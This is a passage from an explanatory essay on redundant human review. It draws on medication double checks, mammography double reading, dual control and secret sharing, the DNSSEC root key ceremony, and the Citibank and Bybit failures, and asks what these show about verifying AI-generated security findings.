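Each reviewer has the same accuracy in both columns. When the two share mistakes, their kappa rises from "moderate" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but five times as many false findings get past both, so a manager who chose the pair with the higher kappa would choose the worse one. Alpha and the ICC rise too, because they also compare verdicts only with other verdicts.

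*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which measures agreement between people who label images, found a similar effect in simulations. Measured consensus rose when annotators followed the same convention, whether or not the convention was good. AI judges can agree closely for the same reason. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two AI judges had high agreement on which answers were correct but shared about two-thirds of their errors. Individual judges rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one.

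### Reference answers and later outcomes

To learn whether reviewers who agree are also right, a team has to compare their verdicts with a reference answer, the best available judgement of the truth. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded photographs for diabetic eye disease, then discussed every image on which they differed until they reached consensus. The majority vote from their original grades agreed closely with the consensus (weighted kappa 0.91), but missed 11.9% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse.

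The specialists discussed only the images they disagreed on, so an image that all three misread the same way kept its wrong grade. This shortcut is common. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, for example, two optometrists graded images from Liberia without seeing each other's grades or the AI's, and a senior specialist reviewed only their disagreements.

A weaker method treats an answer as correct when a person and the AI agree on it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* used this method for images that no specialist had adjudicated. In Amoei and colleagues' example of 1,000 cases, the clinicians and the model were both wrong on 15. If they gave the same wrong diagnosis each time, this method would count all 15 as correct, and the clinicians' measured error rate would fall from 9.5% to 8%.

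Rechecking only the disagreements between people and a model has the same bias. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 cases in which models' answers differed from the human labels and found that many of the labels were wrong. Correcting them would put one model's accuracy at 91%, but the paper calls that conclusion premature because nobody had looked for wrong labels that matched the model's answers.

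The best reference comes from evidence that none of the reviewers used, such as a biopsy or a working attack on a copy of the pharmacy's site. Sometimes that evidence arrives only years later. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) describes an influential 2017 result that the atmosphere of a distant planet, HD 209458 b, contained far less water than expected. By 2025, three lines of work using different data and methods had shown that the low figure was an artifact of the original analysis. Asking more astronomers to reread the 2017 paper might not have revealed this.

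Later outcomes are also incomplete evidence. The vendor's patch will often settle whether the image flaw existed, but if teams keep a system offline overnight, they can't tell whether anyone would have attacked it. They also rarely learn what became of the findings they rejected, unless they follow up a sample of those too.

### What disagreement should trigger

If the question is clear and two reviewers reach different answers from the same evidence, a third reviewer is the obvious next step. In the 70/90/20 example, a finding with one confirmation and one rejection has a 57% chance of being true, so a third reviewer who doesn't know how the others voted will often settle the decision.

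Discussion is more useful when reviewers may have noticed different things. One engineer may have found the distant check that makes the image flaw harmless, and a third vote could outnumber them. But Hesselberg and colleagues warn that people may also agree after a discussion because of groupthink or deference to authority. The team should record each reviewer's verdict before the discussion and ask anyone who changes their mind to name the evidence that persuaded them. When reviewers give scores, the team also needs a rule for how large a gap calls for a meeting. Giraudeau, Leyrat and colleagues (2011) propose one based on the ICC in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*.

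Recurring disagreement suggests that the question is unclear. Some of the specialists in Krause and colleagues' study used a different rule for how close a deposit must be to the centre of the retina to count as a sign of swelling. A third opinion on each image would not have fixed that. Once the specialists agreed on more precise definitions, many of their other disagreements disappeared too. At the pharmacy, one engineer may be judging whether the flaw exists and another whether it endangers the site, so the form should have a separate question for each.

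Replacing reviewers is less likely to help. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and that removing everyone's habitual leniency or strictness would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Reviews by subject specialists showed about 15% more disagreement than the average, perhaps because specialists find more to disagree about. The researchers expect clearer criteria and structured forms to help more, though only gradually.

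A team that investigates only disagreements will never find the mistakes its reviewers share. It should also check a random sample of the findings that everyone confirmed, using a different method such as a trial attack. In the table of shared mistakes, nearly one in ten of these findings is false, so trial attacks on 30 of them would probably expose two or three false ones.

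## Whether a second human checker catches more errors

Hospitals have required second checks for decades, and researchers have tested them by planting errors and by comparing the checkers' findings with later diagnoses. Two people usually catch more errors than one, but the gain is smaller than it would be if their errors were independent, and some routine double checks have no measurable benefit.

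### Nurses' double checks of medication

Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm the drug, dose and patient before a colleague gives certain medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. Two of those three measured whether double checks reduce errors. In one, a study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked.

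In the other study, 43 pairs of nurses were given a simulated patient and two planted errors. When hospital policy required a double check, all the nurses noticed the wrong drug and 33% noticed the wrong dose. When policy required only a single check, the figures were 54% and 9%. But the double-check group handled insulin and the single-check group handled a sedative, so nurses may have been more careful with insulin. The difference for the wrong dose was also small enough to be due to chance.

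Two-thirds of double checks still missed the wrong dose. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and a label, and distinguishes checking from critical thinking. A nurse can catch a wrong drug by comparing labels, but has to reason about the patient to see that a dose is wrong. Similarly, a second engineer can easily confirm that the code quoted in an AI report exists, but may still miss a flaw in the report's argument.

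Checkers can also miss an error in the step they are checking. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. More specific instructions may help. The American safety organisation ECRI cites a simulation in which second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

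The largest trial in Koyama and colleagues' review covered 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards. Recorded errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with single checks to 2.12 with double checks. If each second check takes six minutes, preventing one recorded error takes about 116 hours of nursing time. The true figure is probably much lower, because the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors.

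### When the second nurse already knows the answer

Hospital policies usually tell the two nurses to check separately, but *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a study in which nurses at an Australian children's hospital rarely did. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 (1%) received one. For 93% of the 3,563, one nurse told the other something that could influence the check, such as the name of the drug.

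Where policy required a double check, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without. Nearly all the checks were influenced rather than independent, so the study shows little about independent checks. The comparison group was also small, at 231 doses, so the result is compatible with double-checking lowering the odds of an error by up to 35% or raising them by up to 21%.

Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy didn't require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. They may have paid more attention to a check they had asked for. Westbrook's team adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and conditions, but nurses may still have asked for a second check mainly when they had time to do it well.

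A later trial by the same team tested independent checks in 41 simulations. Pairs of nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes with one nurse checking alone and sometimes with both checking independently. The last column of the table shows how well two nurses would do if each did as well as a nurse working alone and their errors were independent.

| Nurses | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with two independent checks | Expected with independent errors |
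|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

The experienced nurses got most of the theoretical gain and the newer nurses got none. The newer nurses' drop from 73% to 67% could be chance. But they also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when checking first in a pair, which suggests they relied on the second checker. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs than alone. This figure seems to refer to each nurse's own performance, since the two checks together caught more.

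Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. A study of 4,417 patients in an American children's intensive care unit that did stop requiring them found no significant change in reported medication errors, deaths or length of stay, although reported errors are a poor measure of actual ones. A double check there had taken 9.7 minutes, compared with 1.9 for a single check.

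In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, agrees with Koyama and colleagues that good studies are scarce, but still recommends double checks where hospitals use them judiciously. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because the evidence is fairly strong against routine checks in which one nurse prompts the other, while the simulation trial supports independent checks by experienced nurses.

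### Double reading of mammograms

In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calculates that two fully independent inspectors who each find 70% of targets would together find 91%. But according to Cymek's review, some studies of double reading found a small increase in cancers detected, others found no difference, and one found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected.

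The rule for handling disagreements can greatly affect how many cancers and false alarms a second radiologist adds. Suppose 50 of 10,000 women have cancer, and each radiologist recalls 35 of them for more tests, along with 3% of the healthy women. If either radiologist can recall a woman and their errors are independent, the second adds about ten cancers and 290 false alarms. If both miss the same ten cancers, the second adds only five. Programmes can remove many of the false alarms by sending disagreements to a discussion or a third radiologist, but they may also miss some of the extra cancers.

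Hiding the first radiologist's verdict from the second seems to have a modest effect. One study in Cymek's review found that it slightly increased both cancer detections and false alarms.

### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

The best recent evidence on whether every scan needs a second radiologist comes from a Swedish randomised trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. After 19 exclusions, 53,043 women remained in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the double-reading group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

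In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, including any found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
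| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (larger tumours) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse than double reading if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The results narrowly met that standard. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size, although the news site ecancer reported it as a reduction.

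The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with no more false positives. The final figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Yet the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm, so the gain in sensitivity probably overstates the benefit to patients.

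AI support also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, only about one scan in eight had a second reader. The trial therefore shows that a programme can drop most second readings without losing accuracy if AI chooses which to keep and marks suspicious areas for the radiologists. It can't show how much the second radiologist contributed, because no group had its scans read by just one radiologist without AI. It also can't show whether choosing scans for a second reading or marking suspicious areas mattered more, because the AI group had both.

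A security team could copy the design by having one engineer check every finding and using a risk score to decide which findings also go to a second engineer. But the score has to be good at identifying the findings one engineer would get wrong. In the Swedish trial, the software scored scans it had not produced. A model that scores its own findings may be most confident about its most convincing mistakes.

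### Less effort when someone else will look

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can make a nuclear site less safe if each leaves the work to the others, or if managers take more risks because they trust the added protection.

Cymek tested for social loafing with a search task that imitated mammography. In each of two experiments, about 20 people inspected images alone and 40 worked in teams of two, one after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked, and neither the first nor the second inspectors showed less effort than people working alone. In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks. They spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did, but also raised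 fewer false alarms. Teams still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

Other experiments have found larger losses. Cymek describes one in which people monitored an automated system in a simulated chemical plant at the same time as a partner. They checked so much less than people working alone that the two partners together did not check a significantly larger share of the system's decisions than one person did.

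How much people cut back on checking depends on how good they think their partner is. In another study that Cymek reviews, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. Seeing how well a partner performs may matter more than the partner's reputation. Inspectors of ultrasound images who heard that their partner was highly experienced, but then saw the partner find only 66% of the defects, did as well as inspectors who had heard nothing about their partner's experience.

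A machine partner can have the same effect. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards. Half worked alone, and half received boards that a robot had apparently already inspected and marked. The robot caught every defect in the first three rounds, then missed five in the fourth. Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for those who worked alone.

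Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same amount of it. The researchers suggest that students working with the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a manager can't use the time an engineer spends on a report, or the number of files opened, to tell whether the engineer is really checking it.

### Rare errors

People also miss more errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching for tools among pictures of other objects missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did. The effect matters in breast screening, where Cymek notes that only three to five women in 1,000 have cancer, and it will matter more in checking AI findings as models make fewer mistakes.

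A better model can leave fewer errors overall even if reviewers miss a larger share of them. Suppose its false findings fall from 300 in every 1,000 to ten, and a reviewer who used to confirm 20% of false findings now confirms 40%. The number that get through falls from 60 to four, but a team still using the old 20% figure would expect only two. A second reviewer would see equally few false findings and may also miss more of them, so adding one doesn't remove the problem.

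Because real threats are rare, airports insert fake ones into X-ray images of real bags. A team checking AI findings can similarly plant false findings among real ones.

### The rising cost of vigilance

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that as AI improves, organisations have to pay more to keep supervisors vigilant. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and a careful check costs the reviewer effort worth c and catches a share q of the errors. The organisation can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus R whenever the final answer is right. Checking raises the chance of a bonus by only p × q, so it is worth the reviewer's while only if

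R > c/(p × q).

If a check costs the reviewer $10 of effort and catches 80% of errors, the bonus must exceed $125 to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $1,250 when it is wrong 1% of the time and $12,500 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who approved everything unread would still collect the bonus 99 times in 100, so most of the money would be paid for findings that were already correct.

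Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any scheme that rewards accuracy alone, the necessary payment to reviewers grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Random spot checks and paying reviewers for agreeing with one another don't solve this problem. More complicated schemes may slow the increase, but they don't put a limit on it.

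Their solution is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for catching them. If 5% of findings contain a planted error, a careful check raises the chance of a bonus by 4 percentage points (0.05 × 0.8), so a bonus just above $250 is enough to cover the roughly $10 cost of the effort. The expected payment stays at about $10 per finding however accurate the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones, which is again a reason to use the AI's own past mistakes, though there may be too few of them.

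Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists other responses that may be rational for a company: delaying a better AI, choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert, or dropping the human check and accepting occasional failures. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so people know where to look for errors.

Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers weigh only pay against effort, but doctors and engineers also care about patients, their reputations and being right. Yin and colleagues also assume that payments can't be negative. A large penalty for each missed error could motivate reviewers cheaply, since the organisation would rarely impose it, but reviewers might protect themselves by rejecting true findings.

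Still, people seem to check less carefully when the AI is good. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and critical.

### Conditions that make a second check useful

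One of the clearer successes comes from emergency medicine. *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* (Bejaimal and Cheung, 2018) summarises a randomised trial in which pairs of emergency physicians cross-checked each other's cases. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses. According to ACEP Now, one physician usually manages an emergency patient alone and has to decide quickly with incomplete information. A colleague may therefore notice something the first physician had no time to consider, whereas a nurse who hears the drug's name before checking it may do little more than agree.

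Separate judgement helps explain the difference, but it isn't enough. The newer nurses in the simulation trial checked independently and still gained nothing from the second check. A second checker also needs the skill to find the error and a reason to believe the effort matters. Feedback can provide that reason. The ultrasound inspectors had seen their partner miss defects, so they knew their own work was necessary. A team can give reviewers the same knowledge by showing them which planted errors their colleagues missed.

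Second checks don't work if reviewers have no time for them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skip double checks or do them less rigorously because of interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available. They recommend requiring independent checks only in higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them.

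Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites similar evidence from patent offices. When a promotion reduces an examiner's hours per application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Naito also calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. By the same arithmetic, a rule that doubles the number of checks can bring overload forward by 2.6 years. Requiring a second engineer for every AI finding could therefore make both checks worse.

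The evidence for naming one responsible person is less direct. Cymek's review links social loafing to work where nobody can tell who contributed what, and to contributions that duplicate someone else's. This is another reason to put separate questions on the pharmacy's form and make a different engineer responsible for each. None of these studies tested that change on its own, but it would at least prevent each engineer from assuming that someone else had looked at the build.

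## Dual control in banking and cryptography

An older reason for involving a second person, found in banking and cryptography, is that the first may be dishonest. Dual control, which bankers also call the four-eyes rule, means that no one can complete a sensitive act alone.

Suppose the pharmacy chain owes a wholesaler $48,000. Under dual control, the payment typically goes through these steps:

1. A clerk, whom banks call the maker, enters the wholesaler's account number, the amount and the invoice number.
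2. The payment software stores the entry as pending, and no money moves.
3. The software offers the entry to people who may approve payments of that size. It leaves out the clerk, even if the clerk has approval rights.
4. One of those people, the checker, opens the invoice and compares it with the entry.
5. The checker releases the payment or sends it back. If anyone edits the entry after that, the approval lapses.
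6. The software records both names, and the next day a colleague compares the bank statement with the approved payments.

A clerk who enters a friend's account number now needs an accomplice, and a mistyped $480,000 goes through only if the checker misses it too. But the rule doesn't help much against a forged invoice, because the checker will compare the entry with the forgery and find that they match. To catch the forgery, someone has to phone the wholesaler, using a number that did not come from the invoice.

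The second person also has to be competent. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *dual authorization* as requiring at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. A manager who releases whatever the clerk sends does not meet this definition, even though the software accepts the approval.

G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, which reproduces a rule from NIST's catalogue of security controls, describes dual authorisation as protection against insiders. It suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, since a clerk who doesn't know who will approve a payment can't recruit that person in advance. It also advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when they may need to respond immediately. The pharmacy might let one engineer close the site in an emergency but require two people to reopen it.

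### Dual control and split knowledge

Cryptographers often combine dual control with split knowledge. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, says *dual control* means that two or more people must act together and no single person may access or use the protected material. Under split knowledge, the council says, each person holds a component of a key that reveals nothing about the whole key.

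A key can be split into two components so that neither alone reveals any of it. The first component is random and as long as the key, and the second has a 1 wherever the key and the first component differ. If the key is 1011 and the first component is 0110, the second is 1101. Either component alone is compatible with all 16 possible four-bit keys. Cutting the key in half is less secure, because someone who holds half of a 128-bit key has only 64 bits left to guess, which reduces the number of possibilities from 2^128 to 2^64.

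An organisation can have one protection without the other. If two people both know a safe's full combination and a guard admits them only as a pair, they are under dual control, but either could open the safe alone when the guard is absent. Conversely, two people may hold separate parts of a key but read them out to one administrator, who types them in and then knows the whole key. The payment-card standard therefore requires both protections when people handle unencrypted keys by hand, according to WithPCI, a site that reproduces the standard.

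These definitions are fairly stable. The 2020 edition of NIST's key-management guidance was still current in 2026, according to Encryption Consulting. A draft revision, NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), uses the term "split-knowledge procedure" and specifies that only one entity knows each share. In September 2026, the payment-card council published a separate standard for running key operations, but usd's *PCI KMO v1.0* (2026) explains that the standard does not replace the existing rules.

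### Approval by any k of n people

If a key has two components and one holder loses theirs, the key cannot be recovered. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method, now known as secret sharing, that avoids this. Any k of n holders can rebuild the secret, but k − 1 of them learn nothing about it. NIST defines split knowledge in the same k-of-n terms.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. Whoever sets up the scheme makes the secret S the value of such a polynomial at zero,

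f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁x^(k − 1),

picks the other coefficients at random and gives holder number i the value f(i). All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number p, which must be larger than both S and n.

Suppose the secret is 7, any three of five holders should be able to recover it, and p is 11. If the random coefficients are 4 and 2, the polynomial is 7 + 4x + 2x². Holder 1 gets 7 + 4 + 2 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2. The other four get 1, 4, 0 and 0. When holders 1, 2 and 3 meet, they calculate

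S = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 6 − 3 + 4 = 7.

Other groups of three use different multipliers and get the same answer. If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they can work out that S is the remainder when 3 + f(3) is divided by 11. But f(3) is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, so S is too, and they learn nothing about S from their two shares. Real systems use a much larger prime, because the secret is a key of 128 bits or more.

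Once the holders have rebuilt the key, whoever controls the computer they used could copy it. Some systems avoid this by giving each person their own complete key and requiring k separate signatures.

With either method, the organisation has to choose k. Suppose seven holders each have a 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day and a 2% chance of being willing to join a fraud, all independently.

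| Holders required (k of 7) | Chance that too few are available | Chance that enough would join a fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 8 |
| 2 | 1 in 156,000 | 1 in 127 |
| 3 | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 4 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 187,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 39 | 1 in 15 million |
| 7 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 781 billion |

Raising k, the number of people out of seven who must take part, makes collusion harder but makes it more likely that absences will block action. With these invented figures, a k of three or four looks sensible. Requiring all seven would block the organisation on about half of all days.

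### The signing ceremony for the internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into network addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. Those signatures form a chain back to a single key, the root key signing key. Anyone who stole its private half could sign false records that computers worldwide would accept.

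ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. The devices never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). Staff and volunteers meet about four times a year to use it. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, from the ICANN function responsible for the key, lists who has to be there. The main roles are:

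| Role | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic officers | 3 of the 7 for that site | Give access to the smart cards that activate the device, and witness the ceremony |
| Safe controllers | 2 | Open two safes, one with the credentials and one with the devices |
| Ceremony administrator | 1 | Leads the group through a script |
| Internal witness | 1 | Records what happens |

A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, prepares a file of the public keys that need signatures for the next quarter. Verisign sends this file to IANA, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). On the day of the ceremony, the controllers open the safes. Each cryptographic officer has brought the key to a deposit box that holds credentials, as *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains. Three officers'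 cards activate the device, and the administrator uses it to sign the file. The group then seals the equipment in tamper-evident bags, returns it to the safes and publishes recordings. The ceremony usually takes three to four hours, according to APNIC, which counts 14 officers in all. Seven other volunteers, with eight backups, hold shares for recovering the key after a disaster.

IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* also requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the ICANN affiliate that performs the IANA functions. A manager at ICANN therefore can't order three subordinates to activate the device.

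The ceremony checks the file as well as the people. A Verisign representative reads out a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, and the others compare it with the code the ceremony computer displays. If someone had altered the file on its way from Verisign, the two codes would differ.

The figures in the table above assume that holders' absences are independent, but during the pandemic many officers couldn't travel, so their absences coincided. For the ceremony in April 2020, some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff and watched online. This weakened dual control, but ICANN accepted it because the alternative was to have no signatures. The group also signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three, so that it wouldn't have to meet again soon.

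### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

On 11 August 2020 Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Although three people had approved the transfer, Citibank sent them almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

According to the trial court's opinion of February 2021, Revlon was restructuring part of the loan, and the easiest way to process the interest in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter a repayment of the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal "wash" account. To keep the principal inside the bank, the maker had to enter that account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". The maker filled in only the first. A checker reviewed the entry, and a senior manager approved it, writing that the principal was going to the wash account. All three believed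 one field was enough.

Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the approvers expected to send interest. Staff discovered the mistake the next day.

Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and the trial court ruled that they could. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the court reasoned that the debt was not yet due and that the circumstances were unusual enough to put the lenders on notice of an error. Citibank settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020).

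All three approvers looked at the right screen and misunderstood it in the same way. None of them was dishonest, and nothing in the court's account suggests that the checker and the manager signed without looking. This is a common-cause failure, and a fourth approver with the same training might well have signed too. If 80% of a system's users share a wrong belief about one of its fields, three approvers picked at random will all hold it about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

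A different check could have caught the mistake without any knowledge of Flexcube's fields. The interest due was $7.8 million, and the total about to leave the bank was more than 100 times that. Someone who calculated the expected total from the loan agreement and compared it with the outgoing wires would have seen the discrepancy at once. That person would have needed to look at the actual wires, because the approvers' screen did not make the total obvious.

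### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its customers' ether in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. At least three authorised people had to sign with their own keys to move funds out. On 21 February 2025 they signed what looked like a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets, and thieves took about $1.5 billion.

The signers used a web interface made by the company Safe. Attackers appear to have compromised a Safe developer's machine and used it to insert a script aimed at Bybit's wallet, according to an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, described in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The script left the routine transfer on the signers' screens but changed what they were signing. NCC Group's *In-depth technical analysis of the Bybit hack* explains that their signatures gave the attackers control of the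 wallet's smart contract, the program that decides who can move the funds. The attackers then emptied the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea, according to NUS FinTech Lab's *Is the Bybit $1.5B Hack Crypto's Biggest Wake-Up Call*.

The attackers did not need to steal a key or bribe anyone. DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds* reports that Sygnia had found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure at that stage. The signatures were genuine, and the rule requiring three of them worked as intended. If the rule had required five, the attackers would have had to show the same false screen to two more people.

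Each signer also had a small hardware device that produced the signature and received the actual transaction, whatever the web page displayed. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their devices. Blaming them entirely would be a little unfair, because the raw details of a smart-contract transaction are hard for a person to interpret. As a practical check, one signer could use a second computer, with software from a different supplier, to decode the transaction and state its effect in plain words before anyone else signs.

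Citibank's screen was confusing but accurate, so better training or a clearer layout could have prevented the mistake. Training people to read Safe's interface more carefully would not have helped Bybit, because the interface showed false information. Checking against facts from outside the approval screen could have exposed both errors.

### Giving approvers a separate route to the facts

Dual control protects well against a lone wrongdoer but poorly against an error that every checker sees in the same form. Three engineers who rely on one AI-written report are in a similar position to the signers at Bybit, even if nobody has tampered with the report.

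At least one approver therefore needs information that did not come from the model or the report. At the pharmacy, one engineer could get the image program's source directly from its publisher, rather than through the report's links, and compare it with the version on the server. This check doesn't require a fourth signature. It is similar to the fingerprint check at the root key ceremony, where the people in the room compare what the computer shows with what Verisign says it sent.

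The separation between maker and checker also applies to AI findings. If a second copy of a model confirms a flaw that the first copy reported, this is rather like a clerk using another login to approve their own payment. Two account names in the log don't show that two different parties examined the evidence.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) combines a check with an authorisation. When people manually review changes to a company's own software, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not have written the code. Management must then approve the change before release, which makes the review harder to bypass, according to the standard's guidance. The manager may be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so the manager's signature authorises the release but does not count as a second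 opinion on the code. The guidance also warns that code review is tiring and works best in small amounts, which is a reason not to ask the same few experts for every signature.

### Why approving an instruction differs from establishing a truth

A bank has permission to send a payment only once the right people have signed it, and a company can reasonably decide that any two directors may authorise a purchase. But whether a piece of code has a flaw doesn't depend on who signs the finding, so approval from two engineers can't make the finding true.

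A payment also comes with a document to check it against, such as an invoice or a loan agreement, and the checker can usually tell whether the two match. A new AI finding may have no such document. Reviewers then have to produce the evidence themselves, by working through the code or trying the attack, and they can do this carefully and still be wrong.

Refusals also have different consequences. If one approver refuses to sign a payment to the wholesaler, the money stays in the bank and the wholesaler waits a day, so payment systems can reasonably require unanimity. When a reviewer wrongly refuses to confirm a security flaw, the site stays open to attackers. In the 70/90/20 example, requiring all three reviewers to confirm each finding discarded 190 of the 700 true findings.

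Dual control is still useful for the action itself. Even if the engineers are sure of the flaw, the pharmacy may want two people to authorise anything that takes prescriptions offline, so that an angry employee or an AI agent with server access can't do it alone.

The k-of-n rule transfers worst to checking AI findings because it counts signatures and ignores refusals. Three of the seven officers can activate the root key while the other four stay at home, and their absence is not evidence about whether the file is correct. But when reviewers examine a finding and reject it, their rejections are evidence against it. A three-of-seven rule would accept a finding that three reviewers confirm and four reject, even though, with reviewers like those in the 70/90/20 example, it has only about a 5% chance of being true.

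## Replication and independent confirmation in science

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether its result holds, so it can expose errors that the study's report does not show. Reviewers read a paper before it is published, and more readers might find another mistake in its reasoning, but they all depend on what the authors reported. For this reason, scientists don't settle whether a published result is true by counting the people who approve of it.

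Suppose a trial gives a drug to 20 patients and a placebo to another 20, and by chance the healthier patients get the drug. The paper can describe the method exactly and report every number correctly but still reach the wrong conclusion, and an additional reviewer would find nothing to object to. A second trial would probably divide its patients differently, and the apparent benefit would shrink or disappear.

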